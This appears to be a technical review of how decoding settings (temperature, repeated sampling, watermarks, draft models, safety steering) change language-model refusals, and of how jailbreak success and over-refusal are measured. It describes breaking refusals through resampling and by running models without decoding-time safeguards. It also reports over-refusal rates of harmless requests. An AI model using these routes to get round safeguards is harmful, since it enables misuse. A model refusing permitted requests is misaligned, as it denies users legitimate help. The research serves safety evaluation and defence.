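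Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two models, and it agreed with the first judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 89.1 per cent of them. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent. Some of the excluded flips may have been real changes in the models' answers rather than labelling errors, since borderline answers are also the ones that judges disagree about.

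Howard and colleagues compared their panel with three human annotators on 50 answers. The panel matched the human majority on 45. In all five disagreements, the panel labeled the answer a refusal and most of the humans did not. This suggests that the panel may have missed some lost refusals, though the sample is small.

The most reliable conclusion is that repeated sampling makes a coherent non-refusal more likely. For Qwen2.5-7B, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 increased the share of samples that were coherent non-refusals from 4.3 to 6.2 per cent. Drawing ten samples instead of one had a larger effect. At a temperature of 1.0, about 17 per cent of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. Temperature mattered more for Llama 3.1 8B, where that share rose from 3.2 per cent at a temperature of 1.0 to 15.6 per cent at 2.0.

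### What a single answer can't show

Most safety benchmarks test each prompt once per configuration, often at temperature 0, according to Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). A single test at temperature 0 can't show whether a refusal was firm or narrow. Greedy decoding picks the refusing token every time, whether its probability is 51 per cent or 99.9 per cent. With ordinary sampling at T = 1, ten attempts would almost certainly produce at least one answer in the first case, but would do so only about 1 per cent of the time in the second.

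In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, on 50 harmful requests in their original wording. None of the requests succeeded in the baseline test. They then had the model answer each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running models. A judge model found at least one successful answer for half of the requests.

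If all the requests had been equally risky, a failure rate of only 0.7 per cent per answer would have produced that result. A test with one answer per request would usually find no failures on most requests.

In repeated tests, every extra answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless answers as harmful has about a 63 per cent chance of wrongly marking at least one answer in a set of 100 harmless ones. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also scored their 100 answers by keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. This gave a success rate of 100 per cent, but some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the keyword figure is a poor measure of harm.

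*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which is closely related to Broadwater's study, reports a failure rate of about 5.5 per cent even at temperature 0. Broadwater counts gibberish as well as harmful answers as failures, so figures of this kind measure overall reliability, not just misuse. He found that models with similar scores on a shallow test could have substantially different failure rates when he sampled the same prompts repeatedly.

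Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. This is based on a comparison of small samples with the most common label among all 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B. One answer matched that label 92.5 per cent of the time, three matched it 95.1 per cent, and ten 97.8 per cent. At a fixed temperature of 0, a single answer was 98.7 per cent reliable by a similar measure.

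This shows how well a small sample captures a model's typical behaviour, but a determined misuser needs only one full answer. A prompt with 19 refusals and one full answer counts as a refusal in Larsen's comparison. To rule out rare failures, a tester needs many more samples. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three refusals in a row rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent, while ten rule out rates above 26 per cent and 100 rule out rates above 3 per cent.

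These calculations assume the samples are independent. Broadwater makes the same assumption but treats it as an approximation, since answers from a running service may be correlated. If they are, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

A single answer per prompt can still give a good estimate of an average over many prompts, because flips in opposite directions tend to cancel. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, ran the same 60 cases three times, and the attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 of them. Any one run would have given a fair estimate of the overall rate. But the average doesn't show which prompts are fragile, or how often a user would succeed by trying again.

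Better reporting would help with both. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) asks benchmark designers to report how scores vary across random seeds and to give confidence intervals or worst-case bounds. It also advises them to call a result an "observed rate" and to reserve "probability" for calibrated estimates. For open-weight models, designers should also report the number of samples, the temperature and the truncation rule, since the user controls all three.

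The ten-sample figures matter most for open-weight models because people can run them on a home computer, where nobody monitors repeated attempts and each one takes only a little time and electricity. A hosted service can ban an account that keeps retrying.

### Keeping the refusal at a high temperature

Howard and colleagues designed refusal-gated decoding for people who raise the temperature to get varied text and have no wish to weaken refusals. The method uses greedy decoding to find out whether the model would refuse, and samples at the high temperature only if it would not:

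1. The software processes the prompt and stores the intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to repeat this work later.
2. It starts a trial answer with greedy decoding. After each of the first few tokens, it compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. The single word "I" passes, because it could still grow into "I cannot help".
3. If the text no longer fits any opening on the list, the software throws the trial answer away. It returns to the stored prompt and samples an ordinary answer at the temperature the user chose.
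4. If the text still fits, greedy decoding continues, and the user receives the finished refusal.

The list combines common refusal phrases with between 2 and 20 extra openings for each model. Howard and colleagues found the extra openings by collecting answers to a separate set of prompts. They kept an opening only if at least 98 per cent of the answers that began with it were refusals.

The software discards the trial answer, so a prompt that passes the check gets the same distribution of answers as it would without the method. The delay is small because most trial answers leave the list almost at once. For prompts that the models did not refuse, the check used about one to three extra tokens on average and made a typical request 2.2 to 4.3 per cent slower.

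At T = 2.0, the method raised the average share of refusals that survived from 91.9 to 98.3 per cent. The improvement was larger over repeated samples, where the share of refused prompts with a coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2 per cent to 1.5–11.9 per cent. This follows from the design, because a prompt that the check catches gets the same greedy refusal every time.

Howard and colleagues compared refusal-gated decoding with classifiers that screen prompts and send suspicious ones to greedy decoding. Two of the classifiers preserved about as many refusals. But they also sent many prompts to greedy decoding that the model would have answered, up to 77 per cent of such prompts on one test set. Refusal-gated decoding kept high-temperature sampling for at least 98.1 per cent of them.

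Most of the remaining failures involve refusals with unusual openings. In Qwen2.5-7B, the check missed about 20 per cent of the greedy refusals, often because the answer began by changing the subject or arguing with the request. About a fifth of the missed prompts then produced something other than a refusal, so 4.3 per cent of all greedy refusals were lost. In Llama 3.1 8B, the check missed only 2.5 per cent. The missed refusals were lost more often than in Qwen, but the overall loss was 1.1 per cent.

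The method preserves the model's mistakes as well as its correct decisions. The check adds no protection when greedy decoding answers a harmful prompt. If greedy decoding refuses a harmless one, the user gets that refusal every time, whereas ordinary sampling would occasionally answer. At T = 2.0, the share of harmless prompts that the models answered was between 0.2 and 8.1 percentage points lower than with direct sampling.

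A more basic limit is that refusal-gated decoding is part of the software that runs the model, not the weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model can switch it on for every customer, and a writer working at home can use it to get varied prose without weakening refusals. But it doesn't stop someone who wants the refusals to fail, because that person can run the model without it.

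## Reweighting word probabilities: watermarks, draft models and safety steering

Temperature and truncation work only with the model's own probabilities. Other decoding methods use a second signal, such as another model's predictions or a secret key, to make some tokens more likely and others less likely. Some make a model refuse more reliably. Others mark its text as machine-generated or speed up generation, and these could alter refusals by accident.

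### Borrowing safety training from a smaller model

Safety steering runs two small models alongside the main one: a companion that has had safety training, and the same companion without it. The gap between them shows what the training changed, and the software adds that gap to the main model's log-probabilities. For each possible next token v:

log P(v) = log M(v) + [log S(v) − log U(v)] − log Z

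Here M is the main model's probability, S is the safety-tuned companion's and U is the untuned version's. Z rescales the results so they add up to one. Written without logarithms, the rule multiplies M by S / U and then rescales.

Suppose again that an answer can start with only two tokens:

| First token | M | S | U | M × S / U | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
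| Answers | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Safety training raised the companion's odds of refusing sixfold, from 1.5:1 to 9:1. Steering multiplies the main model's odds by the same factor, so its probability of refusing rises from 0.40 to 0.80. If that probability started at 0.05, it would rise only to 0.24, so the outcome still depends heavily on the main model.

Dividing by the untuned version's probabilities keeps the companion's general weaknesses out of the result. If a small companion gives a technical term a low probability both before and after its safety training, the two values cancel and the main model's probability stays the same.

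The rule comes from work outside safety, *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to make a large untuned model behave as if it had been trained further, without changing or even accessing its weights. The paper adds differences between logits, which gives the same result as using log-probabilities because the two differ only by a constant at each step. The same sum can also be read as starting with a small tuned model and adding the benefit of the larger model's initial training.

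Adding scores token by token requires all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining the models' predictions for single bytes of text. It applied the instruction training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

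### Steering the first few tokens

SafeDecoding, an early safety method of this kind, uses a hardened copy of the main model in place of a small companion. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, first train the copy to refuse more firmly. At each of the first few tokens, the software shortlists the tokens that rank highly in both models and scores them:

F(v) = M(v) + α · [E(v) − M(v)]

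E is the hardened copy's probability, and α sets the strength. The software then normalises the scores and picks a token. This closely resembles the general rule, except that the main model serves as its own untuned version and the formula uses plain probabilities instead of logarithms. If the main model refuses with probability 0.40 and the copy with probability 0.90, the result is 0.65 at α = 0.5 and 0.90 at α = 1.

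After the opening, the main model continues alone, which saves computing time and protects the quality of the text. This short intervention can work because safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens. According to the summary of *SafeDecoding*, harmful tokens have more probability than harmless ones under a jailbreak. The shortlist therefore helps only if refusal words are still among the main model's likelier options.

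SafeDecoding cut the success rates of four published jailbreak methods on Vicuna, an older chat model, from 88–100 per cent to 0–4 per cent. On Llama 2, which was already safer, it cut them from 2–32 per cent to 0–4 per cent. When Xu and colleagues tried the hardened copy as a classifier on Vicuna, 8–98 per cent of the attacks still succeeded.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, report that SafeDecoding hardly helps when an answer already starts with harmful text, and that it makes the model refuse harmless requests more often. They propose a method that stays active beyond the opening of the answer.

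Their companion is TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They used the method of Qi and colleagues to train it to recover from harmful openings. They first used it directly in SafeDecoding's formula to steer the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but no single steering strength worked well. Strong steering made Llama 2 worse at mathematics, because TinyLlama is much less capable, and weak steering left Llama 2 unsafe.

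The two models agree more often on harmless requests than on harmful ones, especially early in the answer, so Wang and colleagues use their agreement to decide how to steer:

1. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all of them in one pass.
2. The software combines the two sets of probabilities and accepts the drafted tokens up to the first one that doesn't match the combined choice.
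3. Every few tokens, it calculates the match ratio, the share of recent tokens that came from an accepted draft.
4. While the ratio is high, the software chooses among tokens that both models rank highly. If the large model's favourites are missing from that list, it uses the large model's list instead.
5. If the ratio is low, the software chooses among tokens that either model ranks highly, so it can pick a word of refusal even if the large model considers it unlikely.

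The table compares results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. "Retrained" means the large model itself had the recovery training. An AI judge counted the false refusals on XSTest, a test with harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Method | Harmful answers after a 20-token harmful opening (%) | False refusals (%) | School mathematics score (%) | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.2 | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
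| SafeDecoding | 34.6 | 28.4 | 14.6 | 1.03 |
| Retrained | 4.5 | 29.6 | 11.6 | 1.00 |
| Speculative safety-aware decoding | 5.8 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 0.89 |

The new method nearly matched retraining on safety and produced far fewer false refusals. It also ran faster than the undefended model, because the large model can check several drafted tokens in about the time it needs to write one. The speedup was largest for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which took 29 per cent less time per token. SafeDecoding slowed all three tested models by 2 to 7 per cent.

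The false-refusal figures depend on the counting method. When Wang and colleagues searched the answers for stock refusal phrases, SafeDecoding's rate was 65.6 per cent, more than twice the judge's figure. Their method's rate rose only to 30.4 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent with no defence, so it had a lower rate than SafeDecoding under both counts.

They describe the models' usefulness as largely intact. That is fair for general questions but overstates it for mathematics, where the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell by almost a fifth, from 32.3 to 26.5 per cent. They also marked the mathematics problems in an odd way, by word overlap with the reference solution.

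When Vicuna's answer began with 20 tokens of harmful text, 10.3 per cent of answers were harmful with the method, compared with 26.7 per cent with retraining. Against other jailbreaks, the method did slightly worse than SafeDecoding and retraining. Wang and colleagues suspect that TinyLlama and Vicuna write in styles too different for the method to work at its best. They tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

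### Steering across model families

Models trained further on medicine, finance or mathematics often refuse fewer harmful requests afterwards, and the closest safer model available to steer them may come from another family with a different vocabulary. At each step, AlignBeam, a method from Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), converts the safer model's 50 most likely tokens to text and looks up that text in the main model's vocabulary. About 12 per cent of the tokens have no single counterpart in another family's vocabulary, and the default version drops them.

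The software then averages the two models' probabilities, by default with equal weight. In the two-token example, a main model at 0.40 and a companion at 0.90 would give 0.65. AlignBeam does not subtract an untuned version of the companion, so the companion's other tendencies also affect the averaged probabilities.

AlignBeam starts three candidate answers, mixing the main model with a companion model for the first 6 tokens. The main model then finishes all three alone, and a small judge model picks the safest. The companion in the main experiments was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With 6 tokens of mixing, one mathematics model would begin a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues had to extend the mixing to 20 tokens for that model, and even this did not entirely fix the problem.

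AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate across five main models from 38.1 to 91.5 per cent on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. Refusals were identified by matching stock phrases. A judge model rated 66.5 per cent of the answers harmless before AlignBeam and 97.2 per cent after. This gain is smaller mainly because the untreated models often produced incoherent text, which contains no refusal but is harmless.

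AlignBeam did much less against WildJailbreak's longer, disguised requests, raising the average refusal rate only from 19.5 to 21.0 per cent. Chawla and colleagues explain that these prompts can lead to harmful text after the mixing has stopped. A weaker companion can even make results worse. Applying AlignBeam to the standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which already had safety training, lowered the share of WildJailbreak prompts the model handled correctly from 62.2 to 52.0 per cent.

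The method also increases over-refusal. With the untuned Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, refusals on XSTest rose from 5.6 to 40.0 per cent. XSTest includes requests that a model should refuse, so part of that rise is probably correct behaviour. On two sets of harmless requests, refusals rose from 11.0 to 22.3 per cent and from 10.0 to 26.0 per cent. Changing the mixing weight made little difference on the first set. The companion seems to determine the rate, since in a separate test one with 0.5 billion parameters caused far more over-refusal than one with 7 billion.

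By default, AlignBeam takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, mostly because the main model has to finish three answers. An answer from Llama 3.1 8B took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. With a single candidate, AlignBeam takes about twice as long as ordinary decoding and keeps roughly 80 per cent of the safety gain. Chawla and colleagues report a loss of only 0.4 percentage points on mathematics and medical questions, but they used a single candidate and a more permissive prompt for the companion, so this is weak evidence of the loss under the full safety setting.

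A much simpler baseline, which starts every answer from Llama 3.1 8B with a fixed refusal sentence, did nearly as well as AlignBeam. It refused 97.7 per cent of AdvBench prompts, compared with AlignBeam's 94.4. It refused only slightly more harmless requests, 23.7 against 22.3 per cent on one set and 29.0 against 26.0 on the other, and took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as normal. AlignBeam's extra complexity therefore adds rather little for an untuned model like this one.

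AlignBeam outperformed two other steering methods when Chawla and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter companion model to steer an untuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, 47.3 per cent of the untuned model's answers were harmless without steering. That share rose to 98.2 per cent with AlignBeam, 88.6 per cent with the general steering rule and 87.4 per cent with SafeDecoding.

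### Watermarks that shift refusals

A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets someone check later whether a model wrote a text. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, studied two common types. The first, known as KGW, uses the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a green and a red list, and adds a fixed amount to the logit of every green token. To detect the watermark, a program counts the green tokens and calculates:

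z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text with 90 green tokens has a z of about 6.5, which would almost never happen by chance.

The watermark assigns tokens to the green and red lists without regard to meaning, so a token that opens a refusal can be on either. Suppose a model refuses with a probability of 95 per cent and the watermark adds 2 to the logits of green tokens, which multiplies their odds against red tokens by about 7.4. If the refusing token is red and the answering token green, the probability of refusing falls to 72 per cent. In the opposite case it rises to 99.3 per cent, and if both tokens are on the same list, it stays at 95 per cent.

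With a quarter of the vocabulary green, each of the first two cases has a chance of about 19 per cent, so the average probability of refusing is 91.5 per cent. The average falls because an unfavourable draw lowers a high probability of refusal by more than a favourable draw raises it. By the same arithmetic, a model that wrongly refuses a harmless request 5 per cent of the time would do so 8.5 per cent of the time with the watermark.

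The real models behaved less consistently. Phi-3-Mini refused 14.2 per cent more harmless requests with KGW and 43.5 per cent more with the second type of watermark. It also gave fewer unsafe answers, which Verma and colleagues attribute to general caution rather than better recognition of harm. With the same two watermarks, Qwen2-7B refused 7.0 and 9.1 per cent fewer harmless requests and gave 1.2 and 3.9 per cent more unsafe answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B became less safe, while their over-refusal hardly changed.

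Verma and colleagues suggest that the direction of the effect depends on which list each of a model's safety-related words falls on. The start of an answer may matter most. In a chat model, the same formatting text comes before every answer, so a list based on the last few tokens could favour the same opening words each time.

The second type, the Gumbel watermark, replaces the random numbers used for sampling with numbers derived from a secret key and the preceding tokens, rather than favouring a list of tokens. Every token keeps exactly its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. But a provider uses one particular key, and with a fixed key the same prompt always gives the same answer. The large shift in Phi-3-Mini shows that a guarantee about the average does not protect refusals under a single key.

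Most of these tests used a temperature of 1.0, and the harm was noticeable only above about 0.6. Many services run at around 0.7, where the effect would probably be weaker.

The remedy is to generate several watermarked answers and keep the one rated highest by a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. Verma and colleagues first had to loosen the Gumbel method, which otherwise produced identical answers. With four samples, all four main models were at least as truthful as they were without a watermark. Unsafe answers and over-refusals also became less common. Choosing the better of two answers barely affected watermark detection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score, a combined measure of detection accuracy, stayed at 0.937 with KGW and fell from 0.959 to 0.955 with Gumbel.

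Each additional sample adds less. In their analysis, the gain grows with √log n for n samples, so doubling the gain from two samples takes sixteen. The comparison also somewhat overstates the remedy's benefit, because choosing the best of four samples would probably improve an unwatermarked model too.

### Draft models used only for speed

Speculative decoding was designed to save time. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, discarding the first one it rejects and everything after it. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether an unsafe draft model could influence the main model's answers.

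In theory, a draft model can't change the main model's output at temperature 0, because the main model accepts a drafted token only if it would have picked that token itself. A bad draft only wastes time. Real software may contain bugs or shortcuts, though, so it is worth comparing the output with and without the draft model.

Kadadekar ran three pairs of Llama and Qwen models on 953 prompts covering harmful requests, bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. He checked whether each pair's answers were identical to those of the main model alone, and whether their safety scores stayed within 3 percentage points of its scores. The core experiment produced 16,783 samples. An expansion that used different draft models, random seeds and number formats, and one much larger model, produced another 48,072.

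In the core experiment, 90.7 per cent of 2,859 answers under strict checking were identical to the main model's own. The others differed because of small rounding differences, and only 10 answers changed their safety label. The most demanding test used a draft model that Kadadekar had trained to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 93 per cent for the normal draft model. When it drafted for the unchanged main model, the final text was identical to the text produced with the normal draft model in all 4,006 samples.

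Changing the number format altered the wording much more, leaving only 36 to 53 per cent of the answers identical. Even so, no safety score moved by more than 2.7 percentage points.

The identical texts are stronger evidence than the total of 48,072 samples. Half of those samples repeat the core experiment with new random seeds, which make no difference at temperature 0, so they gave the same answers again. Another 4,006 come from a 70-billion-parameter model that Kadadekar never ran without its draft model, which leaves 44,066 with a proper comparison. Single comparisons could reliably detect only changes of at least about 7 to 8 percentage points.

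The result covers one program for running models and two model families, but not higher temperatures. With strict checking, speculative decoding should preserve the main model's probabilities at higher temperatures too, but some programs accept drafted tokens more loosely to gain speed. The draft model could then influence the answer. Speculative safety-aware decoding deliberately allows this influence by checking the drafts against a mixture of both models.

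### Who keeps the safeguard running

Reweighting can also work against safety. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing the next-token probabilities drew harmful output from aligned models without altering their weights. The protective methods, like refusal-gated decoding, work only if the person running the model uses them, and that person can leave out watermarks applied during sampling just as easily. SafeDecoding, speculative safety-aware decoding and AlignBeam also need a second model.

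These methods suit an operator who wants a safer model but can't afford to retrain it, such as a hospital running a medical model that now refuses fewer harmful requests. Retraining can also make a model less capable. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it cut Vicuna's mathematics score from 24.6 to 11.0 per cent, while their decoding method left it at 22.4. But unlike a safeguard trained into the weights, one applied during decoding lasts only as long as the operator keeps it running.

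## Telling harmful output from output that was merely blocked

Whether a safeguard blocks an answer and whether that answer would do harm are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A model refuses to write fake one-star reviews of a rival café. | A model writes the fake reviews. |
| Harmless | A model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. | A model explains how to close the program. |

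The correct responses are to refuse to write the reviews and to explain how to close the frozen program. Writing the reviews is a safety failure, and refusing to help with the program is an over-refusal. Altered decoding can turn a refusal into an answer in either row, so a count of lost refusals combines new safety failures with corrected over-refusals.

Howard and colleagues recorded 8,512 refusals when they ran their seven models with greedy decoding. Of these, 943 (11 per cent) were refusals of prompts that the test sets label as harmless. The share ranged from 8 per cent for Gemma 4 12B to 17 per cent for the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B. When sampling breaks one of these refusals, the user gets an answer that the model should have given anyway.

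### From a lost refusal to a harm

Even a prompt from a list of harmful requests may be harmless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found many poor entries in the collections that researchers commonly use. One prompt asks about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. Another asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. In AdvBench, the source of 491 of Larsen's 876 prompts, 24 of the 520 original entries ask for bomb-making instructions, so a single topic can strongly affect the results.

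A model can also stop refusing and still produce nothing useful. Yong and colleagues claimed a 43 per cent success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that translated the request. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Wrong answers are harder to spot than empty ones. They may endanger the user, but they are little help to someone who wants to carry out a harmful plan.

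The content may also be freely available. For their test, StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose 313 forbidden prompts that anyone with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour, so that the answers would be easy to check and safe to publish. A high score therefore shows that a model will help with a forbidden task, but not that its help is better than an hour's searching.

### How researchers judge an answer

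The simplest method is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a success for the attacker. This works badly under altered decoding, because a higher temperature changes the wording of refusals more than it reduces their number. In Howard and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 2.0, checking only for stock openings would suggest that more than half of the refusals had failed, although only about 6 per cent of the responses were coherent non-refusals.

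Phrase matching can also mistake other answers for refusals. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, used it to study requests from a cyber-defence contest. Three of the researchers then read 200 of the answers and classed 35 per cent as refusals, compared with the program's 50 per cent. One reason may be that the program's list includes "potentially malicious", a phrase that could easily appear in a helpful explanation of a suspicious file.

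A second method uses another language model to read the request and judge the answer. The result depends on the question that model is given. If it is asked only whether the answer is a refusal, it makes much the same mistake as phrase matching. If it is asked whether the answer breaks a rule or sounds harmful, it may count offensive language as harmful output even when the answer gives no useful help.

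StrongREJECT asks the judge for three ratings: whether the model refused (0 or 1), and how specific and how convincing the answer was. The judge gives the last two on a scale from 1 to 5, which the software converts to a range from 0 to 1. The score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If an answer doesn't refuse and is rated 3 for specificity and 5 for how convincing it is, it scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that agrees to help but then gives nonsense.

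The formula combines willingness with quality because someone misusing a model needs both. Souly and colleagues argue that earlier measures focused on willingness and so overstated how well jailbreaks work, particularly since many jailbreaks also make a model's answers worse.

Five people rated 1,361 answers for how fully the jailbreak had worked. The answers came from four models, which were given 60 prompts combined with 17 jailbreaks. One model had been trained not to refuse, to ensure that the set included some harmful answers of good quality. The table compares several automated methods with the median human rating. All values are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a positive bias means that the method overrates harm.

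| Method | Bias | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Model judge, refusal only | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 judge, harmfulness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Phrase matching overrated the answers by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39), so the methods it rated highest were often among the less useful.

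The moderation classifier has a fairly small average error only because it flagged very few answers and about three quarters of the answers were harmless. Even a judge that called every answer harmless would look accurate on a set where most answers are harmless. On the answers that people found at least partly harmful, the classifier was off by three quarters of the scale.

StrongREJECT did best overall, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the human raters judged how useful an answer would be to an attacker. StrongREJECT was designed to measure this, unlike several of the other methods. The HarmBench classifier, released at about the same time, came close.

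The formula also has weaknesses. A judge without knowledge of the subject may give full marks to a made-up answer that sounds convincing. Because the formula averages the two quality ratings, a fluent answer with no detail could still score 0.5. If a model opens with a refusal but then gives the harmful answer, a judge that records a refusal reduces the whole score to 0. Such errors can't have been very common in the human comparison, since answers that people rated completely harmless averaged only 0.04.

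### How far judges agree

Larsen's two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same label to 89.1 per cent of the 35,005 answers that both of them judged. That sounds high, but most of the answers were refusals, so two judges would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. For these two judges pₑ is about 71 per cent, so κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62. Their agreement beyond chance was therefore about 62 per cent of the maximum possible, which is conventionally considered substantial.

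The two judges agree much less on the answers that matter most for misuse. Claude labelled 2,915 answers as full compliance. The Llama judge gave the same label to 1,417 of them, fewer than half, and labelled 940 as refusals. The reverse, where Llama labelled an answer as full compliance and Claude labelled it as a refusal, happened only six times. The measured rate of full compliance was therefore 8.3 per cent with Claude as judge and 5.6 per cent with Llama.

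Larsen had no human labels, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate. The judges may have disagreed partly because the instructions count a "safety-focused redirection" as a refusal. If a model swaps a harmful task for a harmless one and completes it, one judge could reasonably label this a refusal and the other an answer.

The Claude judge wasn't fully consistent with itself either. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so sampling affected its verdicts just as it affected the answers. Larsen compared pairs of identical answers and found that the judge had labelled them differently in 0.44 per cent of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61 per cent from Qwen 2.5 7B.

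Human annotators also disagree with each other. When Howard and colleagues checked their panel of judge models against three annotators, any two of the annotators agreed on 82 to 90 per cent of the answers. The panel agreed with the human majority on 90 per cent (κ = 0.80), about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators only had to decide whether each answer was a refusal, which is easier than deciding how harmful it was. They were split on all five answers where the panel differed from the majority. In one of these, the model had declined to provide Sherlock Holmes's medical records, and in another, the GPS coordinates of Wonderland. Either answer could be read as a refusal or as a correct statement that no such thing exists.

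With this much disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two decoding settings means little unless the same judge scored both. Even then, the judge may score some kinds of text less accurately than others.

### Where refusals waver

The requests whose outcomes change most from sample to sample are mostly not the most dangerous ones. Larsen used keywords to sort the prompts into 12 categories, and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers received the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyright, 89.3 per cent were unstable, compared with 22 per cent of the 118 about hacking, 20 per cent of the 30 about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. Prompts with alarming words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to be slightly more stable than others, although the correlation was weak (0.18).

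Larsen's explanation is that models refuse inconsistently where the boundary of harm is unclear. This is plausible, since developers have strong reasons to train models thoroughly on self-harm, whereas quoting a song can be anything from fair use to piracy. When a model stops refusing copyright requests, its output may wrong a text's owner but rarely endangers anyone. A small model asked to recite a page from a novel may also make one up, and a judge could label that full compliance even though the model copied nothing.

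The category figures are rough, however. A category with no unstable cases among fifteen prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 18 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation also imply about 132 unstable prompts, which is more than the total reported for any single model. The order of the categories is therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates, and the gap between copyright and the rest is large enough to remain even if those rates are considerably off.

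Howard and colleagues measured harm more directly by resampling prompts that had drawn a harmless answer under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2.0, the panel judged between 0.72 per cent (Qwen3.5-9B) and 1.40 per cent (Llama 3.1 8B) of the new answers harmful. It may have misjudged some of these, since a judge that mislabels one harmless answer in a hundred would produce a similar figure even if every answer were harmless.

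This is reassuring for someone who raises the temperature to write fiction, because ordinary requests seldom lead to harmful text. But the measurement excludes every prompt the model had refused, where a harmful answer is most likely. It also excludes prompts that already drew a harmful answer under greedy decoding.

Between 82 and 89 per cent of the prompts that the models did not refuse were labelled harmless from the start. An average of 1 per cent across all these prompts could therefore hide a rate several times higher among the harmful ones.

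For refused prompts, Howard and colleagues mainly measured the share of samples that were still refusals. They also counted coherent non-refusals, but that count includes harmless evasions and useful replies to misunderstood questions as well as dangerous answers. Multiplying the share of coherent non-refusals by 1 per cent would not be a sound way to estimate the harm from lost refusals, because the two figures come from different groups of prompts, and a request that a model normally refuses is much more likely to produce something harmful once the refusal fails.

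### Refusing people who meant no harm

Under greedy decoding, the seven models tested by Howard and colleagues answered between 78.4 and 95.2 per cent of the 250 harmless but harmful-sounding requests in XSTest. On JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on related subjects, they answered only 69 to 89 per cent of the harmless requests.

Altered decoding can recover some of these answers, but the accompanying loss of correct refusals varies. With Gemma 4 E4B, raising the temperature from greedy decoding to 2.0 increased the share of harmless JailbreakBench requests that the model answered from 71.0 to 76.6 per cent, while the share of harmful requests that it refused fell only from 95.0 to 94.1 per cent. On WildJailbreak, the same change raised the share of harmless requests answered by only 1.4 percentage points and lowered the share of harmful requests refused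 by 6.4 points. A high temperature is therefore a poor way to reduce over-refusal, because it does not selectively remove the mistaken refusals.

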